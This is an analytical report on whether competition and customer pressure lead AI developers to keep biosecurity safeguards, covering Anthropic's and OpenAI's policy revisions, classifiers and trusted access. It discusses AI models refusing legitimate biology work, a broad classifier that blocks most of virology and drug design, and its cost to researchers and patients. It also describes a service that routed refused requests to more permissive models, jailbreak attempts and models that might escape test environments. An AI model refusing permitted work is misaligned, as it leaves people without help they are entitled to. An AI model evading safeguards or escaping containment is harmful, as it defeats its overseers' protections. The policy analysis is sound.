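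Firms may also behave well to prevent stricter laws. This gives them a reason to be careful even when a disaster is unlikely, since officials can respond to a near miss or a damaging report. But the incentive depends on the government being willing to act, and it weakens if politicians promise not to, which makes it an odd argument for leaving firms alone.

Firms may also fear a disaster that would harm the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island harmed American nuclear power. If a catastrophe through either model in the example would cost *each* firm $40 billion, each expects to lose $80 million a year when neither has safeguards. A firm that adopts safeguards alone spends $50 million but cuts its expected loss by only $8 million, because most of the attackers switch to the other firm's model and their attack would hurt it just as much. If both adopt safeguards, each spends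 $50 million and saves $80 million. Shared fear therefore gives neither firm a reason to go first, but it gives both a reason to make an agreement and check that the other keeps it. This is probably the best economic argument for an industry body, and it applies even to firms that care only about profit. A third firm with little to lose could still undermine the agreement by staying out and receiving the attackers that the others turn away.

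*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that markets discipline firms fairly well over small risks and over accidents that hurt their own customers, but much less well over catastrophes that hurt other people. In the AI industry, Trout also sees overconfident founders, a race for market share that firms treat as a matter of survival, and safety research that each firm would prefer a competitor to pay for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance for developers.

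### Will customers pay for safety?

Customers are the remaining source of pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a formal model of how that pressure might work. In the model, a developer sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The developer and the agencies can each spend money on extra safety training. The developer first decides how much to spend. The agencies then negotiate their fees with it, choose their own safety spending and compete for travellers.

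Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others, so it gains more from safety than the agencies gain together. With two agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency that lowers its own costs gains a third more than the industry does.

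This is close to the opposite of a race to the bottom, but it compares spending with the level that is best for the industry. Tsoy also calculates the best level for businesses and consumers combined, still leaving aside any harm from accidents. With only two agencies, competition never pushes their spending above that level. Fiercer competition can even reduce total safety spending, because it shrinks profits and leaves firms less to invest.

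The result is also about the travel agencies, while the argument over catastrophic misuse is mostly about the developer. In Tsoy's model, the developer may spend too little on safety because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. The agencies might be willing to pay jointly for a safer AI system, but each negotiates separately. A legal minimum standard never lowers safety spending in Tsoy's model and often raises it, unless the standard is so strict that the developer leaves the market or the agencies give up on AI.

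Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The mechanism might still apply to biological misuse, but only if customers suffer when a safeguard fails. A travel agency suffers when its own chatbot misbehaves, but that gives it no reason to pay the developer to stop a stranger with a separate account from getting help with a virus. An epidemic would hurt the agency too, but its fees alone would not prevent one.

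Customers also need some way to tell which developer is safer. Chatbots make small mistakes every day, so a business can compare suppliers and switch. But if a model has never helped to cause an epidemic, that may be because its safeguards are excellent or just because no competent attacker has tried to use it. A buyer can't tell which without the kind of testing that developers themselves find slow and expensive.

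Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Biological safeguards often make models less useful, as the backlash against Fable 5's classifier showed. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which may have been a real improvement if the new version stops the same attackers. But users were pressing for access, and in a competitive market a developer with looser blocks could have offered it sooner.

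The mechanism does apply in some cases. OpenAI's vetted biology customers have agreed to cover the company's liabilities if they misuse their access, which gives them a reason to watch their own staff. Many businesses also want a model that outsiders can't trick into ignoring its instructions, and making a model harder to trick may also help block requests about pathogens. Developers can charge for that robustness, but they will find it harder to charge for a classifier whose only effect on ordinary customers is to occasionally refuse their requests.

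## Have developers loosened their safety commitments because of rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their written safety commitments by making some of them depend on what other developers do. But Anthropic's changes mostly concern future models, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the freedom it gave itself. Neither company appears to have removed an existing safeguard against biological misuse because a rival lacked one.

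### Anthropic's original promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic repeated this promise in May 2025.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards in the policy an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what the models that needed them would be like.

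Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It says this worked, because the need to meet ASL-3 led it to develop its classifiers. It also wanted to start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. It expected governments to be helping by the time the most expensive safeguards became necessary, but they mostly weren't.

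In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the 2026 rewrite, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were firmer.

### Changes that had nothing to do with rivals

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026 and gave practical reasons for the changes. In October 2024 it disclosed several small breaches, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version extended the deadline to six months. It also dropped a required safety margin between current models and the danger point, on the grounds that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. In March 2025 the company withdrew a promise to define the tests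 for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

The May 2025 revision matters more for biological weapons. That month, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 and also removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through a theft, and that few employees could carry out such a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the revision lowered the standard just as the company had to meet it. A firm that writes its own rules can fit them to what it can do, even without pressure from a competitor.

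### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, was the first in which Anthropic gave rivals as a main reason for a change. Anthropic described a "collective action problem": if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

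Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up its promise before any rival had forced it to choose between safety and its market position.

Rivals were only part of Anthropic's explanation. It also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It had managed ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, but said higher levels might be impossible for one company. Its example was RAND's strictest standard for protecting model weights, which RAND considers unachievable at present and likely to require help from national security agencies. A rival's restraint would not solve that problem. But a company that cannot build the safeguards it promised can keep its word only by stopping, which hurts it much more when competitors continue.

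Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, broadly accepts this reasoning and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without replacing them.

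In place of the commitments it loosened, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks its models pose. If it goes ahead with a model partly because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs. The board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must then approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. GovAI values the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

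### Promises that depend on rivals

In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic makes three competitor-contingent commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
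| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two commitments are narrower than they look because "highly capable" refers to the automation of AI research, not to weapons. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. A model that was exceptionally good at biology but met neither condition would not trigger either promise to delay. The commitment to copy a rival's better safeguard does cover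 biological misuse, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release.

The commitments also don't cover the case that worries critics most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, because it would not be in the lead and could not say that all its competitors had strong safeguards. It says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

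The commitments still have some value despite these weaknesses. Anthropic has told rivals like the public-spirited firm in the earlier example that good safeguards won't put them at a disadvantage to Anthropic, provided that everyone else has them too.

### What Anthropic promises regardless

Anthropic's existing protections against biological misuse don't depend on what rivals do. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections as a whole, though the details may change. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who gets exemptions, and continued searches for jailbreaks.

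Anthropic's promises are less demanding for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. It recommends that any developer with such a model be able to show that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or steal it. Anthropic itself commits only to applying protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advising governments on the most worrying threats. It expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation for known weapons, but makes no such prediction for new ones.

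Anthropic provides probably the clearest case of a loosened commitment on biological weapons. In March 2025 it added a higher weapons threshold for abilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, but it now promises ASL-3 or better for models that reach the threshold. It is hard to measure how much protection was lost, because Anthropic never settled what the stronger safeguards would be, and it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the current version of the threshold. But the change affects the models for which a failure would be worst.

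### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI made its own change ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has actually done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
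- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that the company will share information to show that its safeguards are still better than its rivals'. The clause covers both of the framework's danger levels, "High" and "Critical". "High" includes models that could help a person with basic training create a known biological threat. "Critical" includes models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

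According to Fortune (2025), the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the rival is more reckless, which makes it less reassuring. In the earlier example of two firms, a careful firm that gave up its safeguards because its rival had none would raise the total expected harm by only about a ninth, and OpenAI would judge whether such an increase was meaningful. OpenAI would still have to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but this requires little when the rival has almost none.

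OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause, and doing so secretly would break the policy, because the company promised to announce it publicly. But rivals can still influence its decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, a judgment the four conditions don't cover, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create.

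The clause in OpenAI's voluntary document that lets it respond to rivals is also missing from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union and shows to regulators. In that framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough, and it makes no exception for what competitors have done.

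### Allegations of rushed testing

Critics have also accused OpenAI of cutting corners in practice. When the company released its revised framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, described accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards to release models faster and had published safety reports late. In Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, twelve former employees predicted that a planned restructuring would encourage the company to cut more corners.

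Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had quietly stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on extra data. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly supports his claim. If the original model was below the High level, OpenAI will ordinarily require no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned version unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Extra training on biology could produce such a jump, but the exception applies only if OpenAI has reason to suspect it. Nothing in the framework indicates that rivals were the reason for this policy.

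OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as using AI to manipulate voters, from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team and divided responsibility for biological and other extreme risks among other units, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. The reorganisation alone doesn't show whether this will weaken the work or spread it to the people who build the models.

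OpenAI has published its more recent safety reports promptly. It released its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the model, in September. Its report on the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 also appeared on launch day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). This timing lets outsiders check the company's reasoning, but not early enough to object before customers have the model.

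### Pauses that cost something

The best evidence that developers have not simply loosened their commitments is that both companies have recently slowed down. A cyberattack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led OpenAI to conclude that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models. On 7 August it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

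Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to do so. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Alan Chan of GovAI said the pause broadly fitted the published policy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said companies don't slow down lightly because it worsens their position in the race. In this case, a written promise seems to have affected behaviour despite the competitive disadvantage of keeping it. But OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing incident, which might have led it to slow down even without a policy.

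OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complained that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose out.

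These pauses were mainly about cyberattacks and models that escape control, so they may not show much about how developers would respond to biological risks. A model that breaks out of its test environment threatens the developer's own systems and can embarrass it within days. An epidemic would mostly harm people outside the company, and investigators might never trace it to a model. A company acting in its own interest could therefore be quick to pause over an escaping model and slower to pause over biological risks.

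### Erosion or realism?

Critics can fairly argue that competition has eroded these commitments. Anthropic cited competition as its reason, as economic theory predicts. It kept the promises it had already found manageable and withdrew those that might require it to stop, without waiting for a competitor to misbehave. OpenAI also gave itself permission to respond to a rival's recklessness before it had announced any need to do so.

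The companies' defenders can point out that conditional promises are more believable than unconditional ones. A company that expected to break an unconditional promise would mislead governments and competitors by keeping it on its website. Conditional promises can also encourage cooperation, though Anthropic's commitments do this more than OpenAI's clause because they specify when Anthropic must do more on safety, whereas the clause specifies only when OpenAI may do less.

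On biological misuse, the evidence so far favours the companies' defenders. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology, two months after it adopted the clause about rivals. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of questions in a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations can use, refused 9.4 per cent, up from 1.8 per cent for its predecessor. Refusal rates are a crude measure, but these don't suggest that OpenAI is matching its least careful competitor. The closest example of a loosened safeguard is Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's classifier after users complained, which Anthropic presents as a gain in accuracy.

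Competition could also stop companies from adding new safeguards, so keeping existing ones is only limited evidence that rivalry hasn't loosened their commitments. The higher threshold for biological weapons will be a harder test than anything in the record so far. If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed it, the company can release the model with ASL-3 protections without breaking any of its commitments, even though it has told the rest of the industry that such a model needs stronger protections.

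## How strict are the safeguards firms have adopted on their own?

A company can loosen its promises about future models and still keep strict safeguards on its current ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done roughly what a cautious regulator might have required, and Anthropic has at times gone further. Some other developers have published much less about their precautions, and outsiders have few ways to check what any company reports.

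### Caution before proof

The best evidence for self-regulation is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The decision grew out of tests on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had concluded that the earlier model was far enough below its weapons threshold not to need these protections, but the model had improved at tasks used as proxies for weapons work. The company therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown the need. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use.

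Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it at the same time without ASL-3.

The United States had no binding rules for frontier AI, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month. The obligation came from Anthropic's own policy, which required the company to strengthen its protections for any model that it had not shown to be well below the threshold. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities therefore counted against releasing it, as it would under a careful regulator.

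Ho and Berg (2025) examined AI firms' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's safeguards were largely justified, because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

At first, though, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found remedies for them. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak, faster than most regulators could amend a rule.

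OpenAI took a similar course a few weeks later. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it said it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. It considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It had already applied early versions of its safeguards to models below that level, such as o3. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

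OpenAI trained its models to discuss dual-use biology in general terms while withholding the detailed instructions a novice would need. A monitoring system blocks answers that look unsafe and starts an automated review. Human reviewers step in when needed, and OpenAI may suspend the account or, in the worst cases, tell the police. The company said it needed "near perfection", with people to catch what the automated systems missed before it did harm, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

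### A block on most of biology

Anthropic went much further with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. It had begun to worry about well-funded groups as well as novices, and its models had become better at scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

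Anthropic responded with the broad classifier that angered so many users at launch, and that a regulator probably would not have ordered.

But the block is less strict than it sounds, because in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model usually answers the blocked request. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. A would-be attacker therefore gets something close to the company's second-best model, which improves with each generation. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 5, which has safeguards of its own, is worse than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could create significant risk.

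Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a researcher whom the classifiers kept from using Anthropic's more capable models. The researcher instead spent several weeks using weaker ones to plan work on dangerous bird flu.

### What the caution costs, and who pays

At launch, fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions triggered any of its safeguards, including those against hacking. The safeguards could still have made the model nearly unusable for biologists, even if programmers never noticed them. If 3 per cent of sessions had been about biology, the classifier could have interrupted every one of them without pushing the total above 5 per cent.

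The August update helped patients, students and doctors more than laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects Fable 5.1 also largely blocks. The classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's words, so a request can fail because of text the user didn't type. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

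Anthropic justifies that charge partly by saying that biology is among the categories in which it wrongly blocks the fewest requests. But the company intends to block dual-use work, so it doesn't count it as an error when the classifier stops a chemist who is designing a medicine. A university counting the same requests would probably report a much higher error rate.

The extra computing is a smaller worry. Anthropic called it "moderate" when it introduced ASL-3, and its researchers have since designed classifiers that need far less of it. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but has not given a figure.

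That phrase also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. If outside biologists could have gained even a fraction of that speedup, the block may have delayed useful research, and patients would bear most of the loss. A firm's safeguards can therefore be too strict for the public's good as well as too lax, since the firm bears only part of the harm from either mistake.

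According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Anthropic plans to do its own early-stage drug research and has bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in stock. Its scientists could use AI capabilities that the company withheld from most other biologists. Nothing suggests that this was why Anthropic made the block so broad. But a company that decides who may use a research tool and also does that kind of research itself has a conflict of interest that a public authority would not have.

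### Letting vetted biologists in

Trusted access is supposed to reduce these drawbacks without helping attackers. Anthropic has offered exemptions from its classifiers since it introduced ASL-3. To qualify, an organisation needed an established relationship with the company and a record of obeying the usage policy, and it had to show that it was legitimate and had basic security. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could switch the classifiers back on.

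Access to the newest models came more slowly. In June 2026 Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a programme in the coming weeks. By August it had enrolled its first participants, but most biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. In September Anthropic expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. It has since launched a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Most professional biologists therefore waited at least three months for a model that programmers could use immediately, except during an interruption in June.

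OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with good purposes. The scheme gives approved users more detail on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. It is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company has also given its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected American and allied government teams and to groups building defences against epidemics, including one developing software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

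Google DeepMind also vets people who want advanced abilities and monitors how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times.

These schemes shift much of the work of preventing misuse to the customer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that drug companies already handle dangerous material under their own protocols, and that Anthropic could "piggyback" on them. That seems sensible, but regulators helped shape many of those protocols, so a private scheme that relies on them also relies partly on public rules.

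Vetting also depends on knowing who the applicant is. Singh reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application that described researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military institute. Intelligence agencies are better placed to notice such links than a company's compliance staff.

### Why firms do it

The companies say they adopted these safeguards because a biological attack could be catastrophic and they would rather act early. There's no particular reason to doubt this, but several of the safeguards also serve the firms' interests. Securing a model's weights protects the developer's most valuable property as well as the public. Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as for questions about pathogens. Anthropic's stated reason is that a copy might have no safeguards, but this screening also protects the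 company from competitors.

Reputation probably matters more as a company grows. Business Standard reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. In the earlier example of two firms, having $50 billion at stake was enough for a profit-seeking firm to adopt safeguards on its own. A company worth many times that has good reason to fear a disaster that investigators trace to its model. The industry also hopes to sell safety, and OpenAI has predicted that safety and security will be profitable fields for investors.

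Business customers give AI firms reasons both to tighten safeguards and to loosen them. A drug company wants a supplier that won't appear in a scandal, but it also wants answers to its questions and privacy for its data. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule in June 2026 to look for attacks spread across many requests. By September it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without storage until a system that keeps the records under the customer's control was ready. The new system may be just as good for catching misuse, but in the meantime Anthropic had given up some of its ability to detect it. Customers' wishes seem the most likely reason.

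Outsiders can't easily tell how much staff concerns contribute. Anthropic said in 2025 that people within the company debated the size of the biological risk, so its employees do not all push for the same thing.

### Was any of it unprompted by government?

The 2025 decisions come closest to self-regulation, because no official ordered Anthropic to apply ASL-3 or OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High. But both companies were already working with government bodies. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic said it had benefited immensely from voluntary testing by American and British government institutes, because governments know more about what attackers intend. OpenAI worked with the same two institutes and with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both companies also had reason to expect laws. Anthropic had hoped from the start that policies like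 its own would shape legislation, and it credits those policies with informing later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The government was more closely involved by 2026. Anthropic developed its biology access programme in partnership with the government and planned to consult it on widening access to Mythos 5.

On 12 June, days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, the company switched off both models for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security powers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that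 Willison (2026) reproduced.

This case allows a rare comparison between a developer's caution and a government's. Anthropic had judged its safeguards robust enough for general release, but the government was stricter for 18 days. The government also acted within days, which weakens the argument that officials are always too slow. But its order separated users by nationality rather than by what they wanted to do, and American users lost access too. The government's reasons weren't published, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found a danger that Anthropic missed or had overreacted.

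### How far the others go

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed for Epoch AI what eight companies had published about biological tests of their models. Their review shows how much the companies differed.

| Developer | What it had published by June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten tests for Claude Opus 4, with the most detail of any developer |
| OpenAI | Four tests for o3 and o4-mini, in a shorter account than for some earlier models |
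| Google DeepMind | Less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 80 per cent of its tests consisting of automatically graded questions |
| Meta | Less for Llama 4 than Anthropic or OpenAI had published |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Nothing on whether they had tested for biological risk |

The table covers tests, not safeguards, and a company that published nothing may still have run some. It is also 18 months old. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which suggests that some have since become more open. But a framework is weak evidence that a company's safeguards are strict. Anthropic noted that, as of July 2025, every framework from a frontier developer in METR's collection mentioned biological risk, and mentioning a risk takes a company almost no effort.

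The differences appear to have lasted. The grant application that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 had come through an intermediary service that automatically sent requests Claude rejected to models with more permissive safeguards. The business running the service had evidently found such models easy enough to obtain.

Strict safeguards at a leading firm are poor evidence that the rest of the industry is strict. An attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly guarded, so the public's protection depends on the laxest of the capable developers rather than on the industry average. Anthropic's safeguards protect the public most while its model is well ahead, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Once other developers catch up, its classifier will protect the public less, even if it works just as well.

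The firms that publish most are the easiest to study, which can make the industry look more careful than it is. Nearly everything outsiders know about the cost and performance of classifiers comes from Anthropic. OpenAI warned in 2025 that not every organisation would take the same precautions.

### Taking a firm's word for it

Ho and Berg concluded that they had to take developers' accounts largely on trust, even those from the developers that had shared the most. They cited Anthropic's tests of Opus 4, in which the company would have considered a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet a sign of significant additional risk. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the model would have needed 125 per cent. This could make sense if scores can go above 100, but Anthropic had not published the range.

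Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full marking scheme for a weapons plan could help someone write one, and a detailed description of a classifier could help someone evade it. But publishing the range of possible scores would help nobody build a weapon. Ho and Berg also point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, because worrying results create extra work and delay. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

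Companies also use different tests. Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders didn't know how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's planning trial. A developer could look safer than its rivals merely because it used less demanding tests.

Strict safeguards can make checking even harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model. If an outside biologist asks a dangerous question and the model refuses, the biologist learns only that the safeguards worked on that question. The biologist needs the company's permission to find out how dangerous the model would be without them.

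Independent testing can find weaknesses that a company's own programme misses. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack Fable 5's safeguards against hacking found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress, but it could have chosen not to.

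## What happens when one developer is careful and another is not?

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try other companies' models until one answers, so a single capable model with weak safeguards is enough. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, call this "safeguard arbitrage". Their test has 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models from ten developers, the least cautious model refused fewer than 10 per cent of the dangerous questions and the most cautious refused nearly all. Many of the permissive models were old or small, so an attacker would gain less from them, but even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

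Which developer is least careful can also change quickly. Within three months, refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence of what people do when a model refuses. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. The same work could have led to vaccines or medicines.

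The first is the grant application that Anthropic blocked in May 2026, which proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came through an intermediary service used by dozens of life scientists. Refusals annoyed these customers, so the service's developer sent refused requests to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the write-ups.

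The second case, in which the classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to weaker models, went better for Anthropic. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data and planning, and much less help than its best models could have given. Yet by then some open-weight models were more capable overall than the ones the researcher was using. Perhaps the researcher preferred Claude anyway, or was also using other models where Anthropic couldn't see it.

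The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass killing. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't judge a scientist's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is trusted access.

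These cases support self-regulation in one respect, because private monitoring found activity that no public body had reported. Anthropic says that AI companies can see uses of their models that governments can't. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government that only tested models before release would not have found any of this.

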